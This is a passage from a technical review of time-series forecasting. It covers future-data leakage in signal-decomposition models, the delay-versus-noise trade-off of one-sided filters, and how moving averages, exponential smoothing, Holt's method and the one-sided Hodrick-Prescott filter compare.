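Zhang and colleagues attributed the problem to the targets. A component computed from the full series depends on later data, so the model had to predict a value that past data could not determine. Their fully stepwise design instead uses the value available on the target date. At the Chaohu station, this raised the score from 0.838 for plain XGBoost to 0.862 with SSA and 0.935 with VMD. At Guoyang, the scores were 0.909, 0.923 and 0.914, in the same order. At Taoxi, where the water level fluctuates most, plain XGBoost still scored highest.

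These gains are overstated. For each decomposition, the researchers chose the settings that scored highest on the same two years they reported, from 9 candidates for SSA and 270 for VMD. Plain XGBoost had no such advantage. At Guoyang, plain XGBoost had beaten the chosen SSA version over the previous two years, by 0.943 to 0.936. The Chaohu gain is more credible, because SSA also raised the score there in the earlier period, from 0.873 to 0.944.

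Another way to keep future data out is to use a moving window, which decomposes only the latest stretch of data. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) describes this option and two others: extending the series with forecasts before decomposing it, or decomposing everything so far and keeping the last few values.

In *VMDNet*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast hourly electricity demand in Poland, New England and New South Wales, applying VMD separately to each moving input window of 336 hours. Their model beat six recent neural forecasting models in eight of nine comparisons. On Polish demand, with forecasts up to 336 hours ahead, its mean squared error was 0.231, against 0.249 for a version without VMD.

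That is a gain of about 7%, far smaller than those in the leaked results above, but the inputs contain no future data. It is less clear that VMD caused the gain, because the full model has a separate network branch for each component, while the version without VMD has only one branch. When the researchers kept VMD but merged the branches, the error rose to 0.274, worse than with no decomposition.

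Quilty and Adamowski (2018), in *Addressing the incorrect usage of wavelet-based hydrological and water resources forecasting models*, changed the filter itself. They used versions of the wavelet transform in which each value depends only on the same date and earlier ones, so new data never alter old values. The cost falls at the start of the series, where the filter needs observations from before the sample. If the wavelet filter has $J$ weights and the decomposition has $L$ levels, the forecaster discards the first

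$$(2^L-1)(J-1)+1$$

values. With 20 weights and four levels, that is 286 months, more than a third of the Wei River record. Quilty and You, in *Package 'fastWavelets'*, provide software for the purpose, although its default setting keeps the affected values.

Results with these one-sided wavelets vary. In *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework*, Quilty (2018) forecast Montreal's daily water demand with an extended version that combines several wavelets. It outperformed many benchmarks, including during the heatwave of July 2010. On the Wei River, Zuo and colleagues found that one-sided wavelets scored about half as well as ARIMA, a standard linear model that predicts a series from its own past. They attribute this partly to the short record, but their wavelet has only two weights, so they lose 16 months of data by the formula, which can hardly explain the result.

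Zuo and colleagues' own method, which combines VMD with support vector regression, scored above 0.8 at all three of their stations. Based on the percentage improvements they reported, ARIMA scored at most about 0.42 one month ahead. The new method's advantage hardly shrank at longer lead times. Even its seven-month-ahead forecasts scored 132% better than ARIMA's one-month-ahead forecasts.

This is probably another leak. The method adds the test months to the series one at a time and decomposes the extended series after each addition. It then takes the last available example, whose target is the newest month, so the inputs come from a decomposition that already included the target. When the researchers built the test inputs from the end values that a live forecaster would have collected month by month, average accuracy fell considerably for most of the decompositions. They attribute the fall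 to distorted relationships between successive end values, which may be part of the cause. To settle the matter, someone would need to rerun the forecasts with inputs that stop before the target month.

Among the remedies, the Chaohu and electricity results are the best evidence that a gain remains when the inputs contain no future data. Fang and colleagues' wavelet and VMD results also support this. The electricity gain is far smaller than those obtained with leaked data. VMD at Chaohu cut the mean squared error by about 60%, roughly as much as EMD with leaked data did for solar radiation, but the Chaohu figure comes from settings chosen on the test years.

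### A case where the leak hardly mattered

Removing future data does not always make results worse. In *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, Hossain and Gani (2026) studied how early in the year satellite data can be used to predict what will happen to meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet. By the end of the season, a lake has drained rapidly, drained slowly, refrozen or disappeared under snow. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 lakes from 2019, 250 with each outcome, and repeated this with the data cut off at 14 dates from May to December.

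The conventional processing used future data in several places. It filled gaps by interpolating between the observations on either side, smoothed over a centred 12-day window, and rescaled each series by its whole-season average and spread. Hossain and Gani instead filled gaps by carrying the last observation forward, smoothed over a trailing 12-day window, and rescaled by the average and spread of the data so far. They also made the outlier filter one-sided.

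Accuracy, averaged equally over the four outcomes, was at most 1.3 percentage points lower than with the conventional processing. On 1 September it was 87.3% instead of 87.9%, and in mid-May it was 3.4 points higher. Both comparisons assigned lakes at random to training and testing, and holding out whole drainage basins gave similar results. The date on which each outcome first became predictable did not change.

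The improvement in May suggests that the replacements did more than remove a leak, since losing information about the future should not help. Rescaling by the data so far may suit the classifier better early in the season. The 1.3 points therefore measure the net drop in performance from switching, and the leak alone could have added somewhat more than that. The unchanged dates are also weak evidence, because the cutoffs are about two weeks apart and the centred window extends only six days ahead. The net drop is still the relevant number for anyone deciding whether to switch, and here it was small.

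### What determines the size of the effect

The inflation depends first on how far the smoother looks ahead compared with the forecast horizon. A smoother that uses data from six days into the future effectively shortens the horizon by at most six days. Suppose a daily series keeps 99% of its previous day's distance from its average, plus noise. Past data then explain $0.99^{2h}$ of the variance $h$ days ahead. The six-day leak can raise this share from 89% to 100% for a six-day forecast, but only from 30% to 34% for a 60-day forecast.

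The Greenland classifier was mostly in the second situation, since it predicted outcomes weeks or months away. Its target was also a category, which no formula can recover from a smoothed satellite signal. Jiang and colleagues were in the first situation, since their models predicted the next value of the series they had decomposed.

A leak inflates results more on noisy series because it can remove only the error that a forecast from past data would still make. Air pressure changes so slowly that repeating the last value explains 99.94% of its variance. Leaked SSA components cut the LSTM's mean squared error on that series by 99%, but there was little variance left to explain. For daily solar radiation, the same leak raised the explained share of variance from 77% to 99.9%, which would make the forecast look far more accurate to a grid operator.

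Finally, the inflation depends on whether the model can work backwards from the smoothed values to the next observation. When Jiang and colleagues gave the LSTM one EMD component at a time, the fastest component produced most of the false improvement and the slow ones added little. A slow component puts only a small weight on the next observation. If that weight is one twentieth, recovering the observation multiplies any error in the model's calculation by 20. Recovering it from a fast component requires much less precision.

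This may also be why SSA leaked more than EMD. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of SSA components normally equals the window length. Jiang and colleagues used three components, and if their window also had three dates, each component reached two periods ahead. The component for the date two periods before the target then contained only one value the model had not seen, the target itself. Because SSA uses the same weights throughout the middle of the series, a single linear formula would recover the target every time. EMD's weights depend on where the peaks fall, so no fixed formula can recover it.

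None of these experiments uses asset prices, but a daily trading test has the features that make a leak most damaging. It forecasts one step ahead, its data include both raw and smoothed prices, and past data explain almost none of the next change.

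## Why must a one-sided filter trade delay against noise?

A one-sided filter smooths using only the data observed so far. Averaging the latest observation with older ones cancels some of its noise, but it also makes the estimate trail the signal, because the older observations are out of date. Both the noise reduction and the delay are easy to calculate from the filter's weights.

### Sending a wave through a filter

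Engineers test a filter by feeding it a sine wave. A linear filter with fixed weights turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same period, so it can change only the wave's height and timing. The gain is the output's height divided by the input's height. The phase is the shift in timing, measured as an angle. Dividing this angle by the wave's angular frequency gives the shift in time steps, which is called the delay when the output is later than the input.

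For example, let the input be $\sin\omega t$, where the frequency $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the length of the cycle. A trailing three-term average gives

$$\frac{\sin\omega t+\sin\omega(t-1)+\sin\omega(t-2)}{3}=\frac{1+2\cos\omega}{3}\,\sin\omega(t-1).$$

The output is the same wave, one time step late and multiplied by a gain that depends on its frequency. In monthly data, a 12-month cycle keeps 91% of its height, a three-month cycle disappears, and a two-month cycle keeps a third. A smoother should have a gain near one for the slow waves that make up the signal and near zero for the fast waves that are mostly noise.

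For a general one-sided filter, let $b_k$ be the weight on the observation $k$ periods before the current one. Wildi collects the gain $A$ and the phase $\Phi$ in a single complex number,

$$\Gamma(\omega)=\sum_{k\ge 0} b_k e^{-ik\omega}=A(\omega)\,e^{i\Phi(\omega)},$$

and the delay is $-\Phi(\omega)/\omega$.

A centred three-term average has the same gain as the trailing one but no delay. Its weights come in equal pairs, one $j$ periods before the current date and one $j$ periods after it, and

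$$\sin\omega(t-j)+\sin\omega(t+j)=2\cos(\omega j)\,\sin\omega t.$$

A symmetric two-sided filter pairs each earlier observation with a later one, and their opposite shifts cancel, so the output wave stays in step with the input. A one-sided filter has no later observations to use. To have no delay at any frequency, it would need $\sum_k b_k\sin k\omega=0$ for every $\omega$, where $b_k$ is the weight on the observation $k$ steps back. The waves $\sin\omega$, $\sin2\omega$, $\sin3\omega$ and so on cannot cancel each other at every frequency, so every weight on a past observation would have to be zero. The filter would then only multiply the latest observation by a constant, which does no smoothing.

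The lecture slides *More About Filter Design* (2025) recommend the next best option, a filter that delays all waves equally, which preserves the signal's shape. DSPRelated's *Filters Preserving Phase*, a textbook chapter, shows that a one-sided filter does this if its $N$ weights are symmetric about their midpoint. The delay is then $(N-1)/2$ periods, the distance from the midpoint to the present.

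### Delay and noise from the weights

Forecasters mostly want the slow movements of a series, so the most useful single measure of delay is the delay on a steady trend. Suppose the input rises by one unit per period, so that $x_t=t$, and the weights add up to one. The output is

$$\sum_k b_k(t-k)=t-\sum_k k\,b_k.$$

The delay is therefore $\sum_k k\,b_k$, the average age of the data, with each observation's age multiplied by its weight.

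Suppose each observation contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In a weighted sum of independent terms, each term's variance is multiplied by its squared weight, so the noise left in the output has variance $\sigma^2\sum_k b_k^2$. The filter therefore keeps a share $\sum_k b_k^2$ of the noise variance. Wildi (2026), in *The Accuracy Smoothness Dilemma in Prediction*, uses the same sum for the variance of a filtered white-noise series.

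A trailing average of $N$ terms puts $1/N$ on each of the ages $0,1,\dots,N-1$. Its delay is $(N-1)/2$, and it keeps $N\times(1/N)^2=1/N$ of the noise variance. Exponential smoothing puts a weight $a$ on the latest observation and shrinks the weight by a factor of $1-a$ with each further period back. The same two sums give

$$\text{delay}=\sum_{k\ge0}k\,a(1-a)^k=\frac{1-a}{a},\qquad \text{noise kept}=\sum_{k\ge0}a^2(1-a)^{2k}=\frac{a}{2-a}.$$

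Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, gives the average age for a trailing average as $(N+1)/2$. This is one period more than the figure used here because he counts from the period being forecast, which is one step after the last observation. With five terms, his average age is three periods instead of two.

By these formulas, exponential smoothing with $a=2/(N+1)$ has the same delay as an $N$-term trailing average and keeps the same share of the noise. With $N=9$, $a$ is 0.2, the delay is four periods and the share is 0.111. If weekly sales are growing by 10 units a week, either filter's estimate will be 40 units too low.

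In both cases, a filter with delay $d$ keeps $1/(2d+1)$ of the noise variance. A delay of one period leaves a third of it, four periods a ninth, and 12 periods a twenty-fifth. Halving the remaining variance therefore requires roughly twice the delay.

Other weights can improve on this only slightly unless some of them are negative. For a delay of four periods, the nonnegative weights with the smallest sum of squares decline in a straight line and reach zero 13 periods back. They keep 0.099 of the noise variance instead of 0.111.

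### Removing the delay on a steady trend

Negative weights can remove the delay on a trend. The simplest way is to fit a straight line by least squares to the last nine observations and take its value at the latest date. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted line coincides with it, so there is no delay. The weights fall in equal steps from 0.378 on the latest observation to −0.156 on the oldest. The negative weights on the oldest observations bring the weighted average age of the data to zero.

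For a line through the last $N$ points, the share of noise variance kept is

$$\frac{2(2N-1)}{N(N+1)},$$

which for nine points is 34/90, or 0.378. That is 3.4 times the share kept by the nine-term average. In the end-point filters they study, Proietti and Luati also found the estimates too volatile when local polynomials simply adapt to the edge of the data. They proposed filters that accept some error in following the signal's slope or curvature in return for less noise.

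On a steady trend, fitting the line to more points reduces noise without adding delay. By the formula, a line through 35 points keeps only 0.110 of the noise variance, slightly less than the nine-term average. But real signals bend, so the table adds two tests in which the slope changes. One is a cycle lasting 24 periods. The other is a noise-free series that rises by one unit per period to a sharp peak and then falls at the same rate. For that series, the last column gives the number of periods between the true peak and the peak in the output.

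| One-sided filter | Delay on a trend | Noise variance kept | Gain, 24-period cycle | Delay, 24-period cycle | Peak late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-term average | 4 | 0.111 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Exponential smoothing, $a=0.2$ | 4 | 0.111 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Nine-point line | 0 | 0.378 | 1.20 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 35-point line | 0 | 0.110 | 0.22 | 4.1 | 4 to 5 |

The 35-point line shows the peak no earlier than the nine-term average does. It also keeps rising after the peak and ends up as much as 9.6 units too high, while the nine-term average is never off by more than 4. The 35-point line nearly removes the 24-period cycle too, which is a serious fault if the cycle is part of the signal.

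The nine-point line reacts fastest, but it lets in more noise and exaggerates the cycle by 20%. Exponential smoothing and the nine-term average look identical in the first two columns, but exponential smoothing follows the cycle with 1.2 periods less delay and flattens it more.

The trade-off therefore also involves distortion, because a filter can follow a trend with little delay and still remove most of the noise if we let it distort the rest of the signal.

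### Accuracy, timeliness and smoothness

Wildi and McElroy (2019), in *The trilemma between accuracy, timeliness and smoothness in real-time signal extraction*, make this precise. They begin with a target, usually the output of a two-sided filter, and look for the one-sided filter that comes closest to it. If the target has gain $A$ and phase $\Phi$, and the one-sided filter has gain $\hat A$ and phase $\hat\Phi$, the squared difference between them at each frequency is

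$$(A-\hat A)^2+4A\hat A\,\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\Phi-\hat\Phi}{2}\right).$$

The first term is the error in height and the second is the error in timing. The mean squared error adds these up over all frequencies, giving more weight to the frequencies where the series varies most.

They then divide the frequencies into those the target mostly keeps, with a gain of at least one half, and those it mostly removes. This splits the mean squared error into three parts:

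- Accuracy is the error in height among the slow waves that the target keeps.
- Timeliness is the error in timing among the same waves.
- Smoothness is the error in height among the fast waves that the target removes, in other words the noise that the one-sided filter lets through.

A fourth part, the timing error among the fast waves, is zero if the target removes those waves completely and is usually negligible otherwise.

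Minimising the mean squared error gives the three parts equal weight. A user who cares more about one part can change the weights and get a different filter. The possible weightings form a triangle, with equal weights at the centre and all the weight on a single part at each corner. No filter of the same length can beat the equal-weight filter on all three parts, because the equal-weight filter already has the smallest possible total error. But a filter can beat it on two parts by doing worse on the third.

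Wildi and McElroy give figures for an artificial series in which each value is noise plus a quarter of the previous value, a pattern they had fitted to monthly growth in industrial production. The target keeps cycles of two years or longer.

| Filter | Accuracy error | Timeliness error | Smoothness error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squared error | 0.0212 | 0.0187 | 0.0240 | 0.0639 |
| More weight on timeliness and smoothness | 0.1143 | 0.0005 | 0.0024 | 0.1172 |
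| Most weight on timeliness | 0.1045 | 0.00001 | 0.0065 | 0.1109 |

The second filter removes 97% of the timeliness error and 90% of the smoothness error, but increases the total error by 84%. The third filter has almost no delay on the slow waves.

The increase in total error overstates how much worse a forecasting model would perform. Part of the accuracy error arises because the reweighted filters produce output that is too small, and Wildi and McElroy note that rescaling would fix this. A regression that takes the smoothed value as an input rescales it automatically through its coefficient.

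The real-data example uses Indian industrial production from April 1994 to May 2017 to estimate growth trends with cycles of 12 years or more. The reweighted filter was smoother than the least-squared-error filter and reached the 2001 low about a year sooner. It also showed growth picking up from 2015, which the least-squared-error filter missed. The 2001 result is useful evidence about timing. The 2015 upturn is not yet evidence, because the data end in 2017, too early to compute the two-sided trend that could confirm it for such long cycles.

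### Forecasts that lag the future

When a filter is used to forecast a later value, its target is the series itself, noise included, so it has no fast waves to remove. Smoothness drops out, and the trade-off is only between accuracy and timeliness. The best forecast by squared error often moves with the present value rather than ahead of it.

In the earlier example, where each shock fades by a tenth per period and disappears after nine, the best five-step forecast tracks the current value more closely than the one it predicts. Of the shocks so far, only the latest five will still have any effect five periods ahead, and each will have faded by the same factor, $0.9^5$. The best forecast is therefore $0.9^5$ times the part of today's value that comes from those five shocks, so it rises and falls at about the same time as the series.

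Forecasting further ahead barely reduces the delay. For another process, in which each value depends on the previous three, Wildi calculates that the delay on a steady trend is 4.01 periods for the best three-step forecast and 3.96 for the best 20-step forecast.

He proposes two ways to make a forecast earlier. The first, decoupling from the present, looks for the forecast that correlates most with the future value among all those with a chosen, lower correlation with the current value. The solution is simple. If $\gamma_h$ holds the weights of the ordinary $h$-step forecast and $\gamma_0$ those of the current value, both expressed as weights on past shocks, the new weights are

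$$b=\lambda_1\gamma_h+\lambda_2\gamma_0.$$

To gain a lead, $\lambda_2$ is normally negative, so the method subtracts part of the current value from the ordinary forecast. For the series with fading shocks, the results are:

| Forecast | Correlation with the present | Correlation five periods ahead | Lead over the ordinary forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($\gamma_5$) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0 |
| $1.62\gamma_5-0.51\gamma_0$ | 0.43 | 0.42 | 2 |
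| $1.80\gamma_5-0.79\gamma_0$ | 0.00 | 0.26 | 4 |

The first two periods of lead reduce accuracy less than the next two. The share of the future value's variance that the forecast can explain, which is the squared correlation, falls from 26% to 18% and then to 7%. Wildi treats each set of weights as an arrow, and the correlation with the future value is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the new forecast's arrow and the ordinary forecast's. As that angle grows from zero, the cosine falls slowly at first and then faster.

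The second method, peak correlation shifting, changes how the forecast correlates with the series at different leads. An ordinary forecast correlates most strongly with the series at the present, and the correlation declines towards the target date. The method limits or reverses this decline over the last step before the target, which tends to move the peak to the target date.

Wildi applies it to US GDP growth from 1992 to early 2024 and obtains an indicator whose correlation peaks four quarters ahead. But he assumes for this purpose that growth is white noise, and past values of white noise cannot predict future ones. The indicator instead predicts the later output of a one-sided HP filter, which is smooth enough to be partly predictable even when growth is not. He therefore says it is not a forecast in the usual sense.

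Wildi also proves that, for a given correlation with the target, no linear forecast can lead by more than his do. Requiring that correlation to stay positive generally caps the lead, and forecasts close to the cap become poor or strange. For one of his test processes, removing all correlation with the present cuts the correlation five periods ahead to 0.04, which is close to useless. For the process with three lags, the same change turns a rising trend into a falling one.

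In the simplest persistent process, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise, so the ordinary forecast at every horizon is the current value times a constant. Subtracting some of the current value then changes only the size of the forecast, so the method cannot help unless the user first alters the weights slightly.

A forecaster judged on squared error has no reason here to switch from the ordinary forecast. Accepting a less accurate forecast to get an earlier signal makes sense when being late does more harm than getting the level wrong, as it might for a central bank watching for a recession.

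### False turning points

Smoothness has its own measure, the average time between changes of sign. A trend estimate whose growth changes sign every two months announces a turning point every two months, and most of these will be false. For a series that is normally distributed around zero, a formula going back to Rice in 1944 gives the average time as

$$\frac{\pi}{\arccos\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive values. For white noise, $\rho$ is zero and the answer is two periods.

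Minimising squared error can produce a forecast much less smooth than its target. Wildi (2026), in *Sign Accuracy, Mean-Squared Error and the Rate of Zero Crossings*, gives the example of a series made of the current shock plus half the previous one. If the current shock is known, the best forecast of the next value is half that shock. Successive forecasts are therefore independent and change sign every two periods on average, while the series changes sign about every 2.7 periods.

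The same thing happens with trends, only more severely. In *Zero Crossings on the Accuracy-Smoothness Frontier*, Wildi (2026) estimates the current trend of US industrial production from monthly data beginning in 1982. The target is the two-sided HP trend with a penalty of 14,400. He compares three one-sided filters: one that minimises squared error, the ordinary one-sided HP filter, and his own, which minimises squared error among filters whose output changes direction no more often than theory predicts for the one-sided HP filter.

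| One-sided filter | Mean squared error against the two-sided trend | Months between sign changes in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Least squared error | 0.00024 | 2.3 |
| Wildi's filter | 0.00037 | 14.0 |
| One-sided HP | 0.00050 | 12.9 |

Because the series is in logarithms, errors can be read as percentages of the level of production. The filter with the least squared error (a typical error of about 1.5%) changes direction almost as often as pure noise would, so nobody could use it to date recessions. Wildi's filter changes direction about one-sixth as often, but its squared error is 54% higher (a typical error of about 1.9%). The one-sided HP filter is about as smooth as Wildi's, but its squared error is 35% higher again (a typical error of about 2.2%). It does better than Wildi's filter in the middle of long expansions and contractions, but it overshoots at peaks and troughs and turns later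 there.

I would read the comparison between the last two filters cautiously. In theory both should change direction about every 10.3 months, and Wildi suggests that the gap between 14.0 and 12.9 may reflect the small number of sign changes in the sample. The evaluation covers only three recessions. The large difference between the first filter and the other two is more reliable because the theory also predicts it, with the formula giving 2.1 months for the first.

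A filter can lose much of its smoothness when it cannot use later data. In a longer simulation, using a random walk of ten million steps and a penalty of 129,600, the growth of the two-sided HP trend changed sign every 59.5 periods on average, compared with every 7.7 periods for the one-sided version. An analyst who chose the HP filter because its historical trend has few turning points would therefore see almost eight times as many in live use.

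## How do moving averages, exponential smoothing and rolling splines compare?

A nine-term trailing average and exponential smoothing with $a=0.2$ lag a steady trend by the same amount and let through the same share of noise. But they behave differently when a series jumps, when it contains an outlier, and in the first few periods of data. These differences also matter when choosing a one-sided smoother for forecasting.

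### Trailing and weighted averages

If $\ell_t$ is the estimate at date $t$, the update for a trailing average of $N$ terms is

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\frac{y_t-y_{t-N}}{N}.$$

When the series jumps to a new level, an $N$-point moving average changes by $1/N$ of the jump with each new observation, so it reaches the new level after exactly $N$ observations.

The formula also shows the typical failure of a moving average, which is that the observation leaving the window affects the average as much as the one entering it. A single reading 12 units too low pulls a 12-month average down by one unit for a year. When that reading drops out, the average rises by one unit even if nothing happened that month, an effect economists call a base effect.

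Goulet Coulombe and Klieber (2025), in *An Adaptive Moving Average for Macroeconomic Monitoring*, show the problem in US consumer prices. Energy prices fell sharply in November 2008, and the 12-month average of monthly inflation spread the drop over the following year. The three-month average was back on target by early 2009, but the 12-month average did not return to target until 2010. After the pandemic, the 12-month average showed inflation slowing gradually, but most of the slowdown came from one abrupt shift in July 2022.

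A weighted average softens the base effect by giving old observations less weight before they drop out. For example, 13 weights that fall in a straight line from 13/91 to 1/91 give the same delay as the nine-term average, with slightly less noise. After three observations, the weighted average reflects 40% of a jump, compared with 33% for the nine-term average, but it takes 13 observations to reflect the full jump instead of nine.

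### Exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing moves the previous estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+a\,(y_t-\ell_{t-1}).$$

The forecaster has to store only one number per series, which helps a retailer with thousands of products. Zhu's retailer sold 1,020, 1,090, 1,015, 1,120 and 1,030 units in successive weeks. If the first estimate is 1,020 and $a=0.2$, the estimates for weeks 2 to 5 are 1,034, 1,030, 1,048 and 1,045.

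The starting value strongly influences the estimates in a short series like this one. Its weight is multiplied by 0.8 each week, so week 1 sales still carry 41% of the weight in the week 5 estimate.

After a jump, exponential smoothing covers $1-0.8^n$ of the distance to the new level in $n$ observations, which is 49% after three and 87% after nine. The nine-term average covers all of it in nine. Exponential smoothing is closer to the new level through the seventh observation, and the nine-term average is closer from the eighth. Exponential smoothing also reacts more than the average to a single odd reading, but the effect fades smoothly, so there is no base effect.

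It fails mainly when the data have a trend. Its forecast is the same for every future date, so the error grows with the horizon. If sales rise by 10 units a week, a 40-unit shortfall in the estimate becomes a 140-unit shortfall in the forecast ten weeks ahead.

### Holt's trend and damping

Charles Holt added a second recursion in the 1950s to track the slope. With $s_t$ for the estimated slope and $c$ for its smoothing weight,

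$$\ell_t=a\,y_t+(1-a)(\ell_{t-1}+s_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=c\,(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-c)\,s_{t-1}.$$

The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is $\ell_t+h\,s_t$. On a straight line, the delay shrinks to zero once the slope estimate has settled.

Holt's method can forecast poorly after a jump because it treats part of the jump as growth. Suppose weekly sales go from 1,000 to 1,100 and stay there. With $a=c=0.2$, Holt's estimate of the level after six weeks is 1,098, close to the true level, but its estimate of the slope is 11.3 units a week, so it forecasts sales of 1,234 in another 12 weeks. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts 1,074.

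Damping limits the damage by shrinking the slope each period. The forecaster replaces $s_{t-1}$ with $\phi s_{t-1}$ in both recursions, where $\phi$ is a little below one, and the forecast becomes

$$\ell_t+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,s_t.$$

With $\phi=0.9$, the 12-week forecast in the example is 1,146. Over long horizons, the forecast levels off as its total growth approaches $\phi/(1-\phi)$ times the current slope. The Python library statsmodels keeps $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.98 by default, so this multiple can range from 4 to 49.

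| One-sided smoother | Jump covered after 3 observations | After 9 | Delay on a trend | Noise variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-term average | 33% | 100% | 4 | 0.111 |
| 13 terms, linear weights | 40% | 89% | 4 | 0.099 |
| Exponential, $a=0.2$ | 49% | 87% | 4 | 0.111 |
| Holt, $a=c=0.2$ | 57% | 120% | 0 | 0.191 |
| Damped Holt, $\phi=0.9$ | 56% | 109% | 1.4 | 0.162 |

Holt's overshoot peaks at 25% of the jump, 12 observations after the change. Damping roughly halves the overshoot but brings back some delay.

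### When is exponential smoothing the best choice?

Milton Friedman suggested in 1956, with an informal argument, that people forecast their income by exponential smoothing. In 1960 John Muth showed that this method gives the best possible forecast when the series is a random walk observed with noise. The underlying signal follows $\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\eta_t$, so it takes a random step $\eta_t$ each period and has no tendency to return to an earlier level. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* gives a short derivation of the result using the Kalman filter.

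Measure all variances relative to the noise variance, and let $r$ be the variance of the signal's steps. Suppose that before $y_t$ arrives, the estimate of the signal has error variance $p$. The new estimate puts weight $k$ on $y_t$ and $1-k$ on the old estimate, so its error variance is

$$(1-k)^2p+k^2.$$

This is smallest when $k=p/(1+p)$, and its value there is $k$ itself. The signal then takes another step, which raises the error variance to $k+r$. Once the filter has settled, this must equal $p$ again. Since $p=k/(1-k)$, we have $k/(1-k)=k+r$, or

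$$\frac{k^2}{1-k}=r.$$

The weight is now constant, so the Kalman filter has become exponential smoothing with $a=k$. For this kind of series, no one-sided linear filter has a smaller mean squared error, and no nonlinear one does either if the steps and the noise are normally distributed.

For a ratio of 0.05, the best $a$ is 0.2. QuantEcon's example has a ratio of 0.04 and a weight of 0.181. Koopman's lecture slides, *Local Level Model* (2016), give the error variance as the weight times the noise variance, so with $a=0.2$ the error variance is 0.2 times the noise variance. On the same series and in the same units, the error variance is 0.21 for the 13-term weighted average, 0.24 for the nine-term average and 0.28 for Holt's method with the settings in the table. Holt's method has the largest error because it estimates a trend that the series does not have.

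The Kalman filter also reduces the influence of the starting value. It begins with a very large error variance, so the weight it gives each observation when it arrives is almost 1 for the first, about 0.51 for the second, 0.36 for the third, and so on down to 0.2. With Zhu's five weeks of sales, the first week would end up with 17% of the weight instead of 41%.

A forecaster can check whether the model is plausible by measuring the correlation between successive changes in the series. Koopman shows that the model implies a correlation of $-1/(2+r)$ between successive changes and none between changes further apart. When the ratio $r$ is 0.05, the correlation between successive changes is −0.49. If the measured correlation is close to zero instead, the series is close to a random walk, and smoothing only adds delay.

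### The value of hindsight

The same model shows exactly how much a forecaster loses by not having later data. Data up to the present give an estimate with an error variance of 0.2. By symmetry, an analyst who had only the later observations could run the filter backwards and arrive at date $t$ with an error variance of 0.25. This is $p$, since that analyst has not used $y_t$. The two errors are independent, so the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, and the result has error variance

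$$\frac{1}{1/0.2+1/0.25}=\frac{1}{9}\approx 0.111.$$

Hindsight thus cuts the error variance by 44%.

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, define a one-sided filter and a two-sided smoother whose weights shrink at the same rate with distance from the current date. If each further period multiplies the weight by 0.8, the smoother's weights add up to 9 before scaling, so the current observation gets 1/9 of the weight. In this model, the leverage, or weight on the date's own observation, equals the error variance for both the filter and the smoother.

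For any $a$, the error variance is $a$ in real time and $a/(2-a)$ once later data are available. Later data remove almost half the error variance when the signal is very slow and $a$ is close to zero, but little of it when the signal moves so fast that $a$ is close to one.

This gap exists because future observations are not available in real time. No other one-sided filter can reduce it, because exponential smoothing is already the best one for this series.

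The estimate improves quickly as later observations arrive, though. Each one removes 36% of the remaining gap, so the error variance is 0.168 after one and 0.121 after five. A retailer can judge whether demand shifted last month much more reliably than whether it shifted this week.

These figures assume that the model is right and that the forecaster knows the ratio. Real series have breaks and changing noise, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the loss.

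### Rolling splines and the one-sided HP filter

To make a rolling spline, the forecaster refits a smoothing spline to the data so far each time a new observation arrives, and stores only the last value of the curve. The stored values form a one-sided series.

The one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter is the best-known example. Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler (2020), in *On adjusting the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter*, define it as the ordinary filter run on an expanding sample, with only the latest trend value kept each time. Refitting hundreds of times is unnecessary because, as Hamilton notes, a single pass of the Kalman filter gives the same values if it starts with a very large variance.

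Ganev (2020), in *Real-Time vs. Full-Sample Performance of One-Sided and Two-Sided HP Filters*, argues that the one-sided version does not solve the end-point problem. Using GDP data for 27 EU countries, he finds that it spreads the bias at the end of the sample over the entire series. This is a drawback for describing history but an advantage for a model input, because the historical values then have the same kind of error as the value used in a live forecast.

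The one-sided HP filter and Holt's method both follow from a model in which the trend's slope changes at random, but the HP filter also assumes that the level has no shocks of its own. The constants in Hamilton's formula imply that, once the effect of the starting values has worn off, the HP filter with a penalty of 1600 is Holt's method with $a=0.20$ and $c=0.11$. It therefore has no delay on a steady trend and keeps 0.156 of the noise variance. After a jump, it covers 54% of the distance to the new level in three quarters, passes that level in the eighth quarter, and overshoots it by almost 19% about 15 quarters after the jump.

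This also explains Hamilton's finding that changes in the one-sided trend remain forecastable. Each quarter, the trend moves by the previous quarter's slope plus a fifth of the latest forecast error. The slope changes slowly, so much of the next move is known in advance, whatever the data are.

In Wolf and colleagues' simulations of a random walk, filtered with a penalty of 1600, the one-sided cycle has a correlation of 0.80 with its value one quarter earlier, compared with 0.72 for the two-sided cycle. Removing the future data eliminated the look-ahead bias but made the cycle more persistent.

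The one-sided HP cycle is always about 0.8 times the one-step forecast error. If the HP model were correct, these errors would be unpredictable, so strong persistence in the one-sided cycle is a sign that the model doesn't fit.

### Should one adjust the one-sided HP filter?

Wolf and colleagues argue that economists should not use the one-sided filter with the same penalty as a real-time version of the two-sided filter. The one-sided cycle contains more slow movement, keeping 8% of the variance of swings of about 17 years, compared with 1% for the two-sided cycle. The one-sided cycle also loses about a fifth of the variance of fast movements, because the trend absorbs part of every unexpected change.

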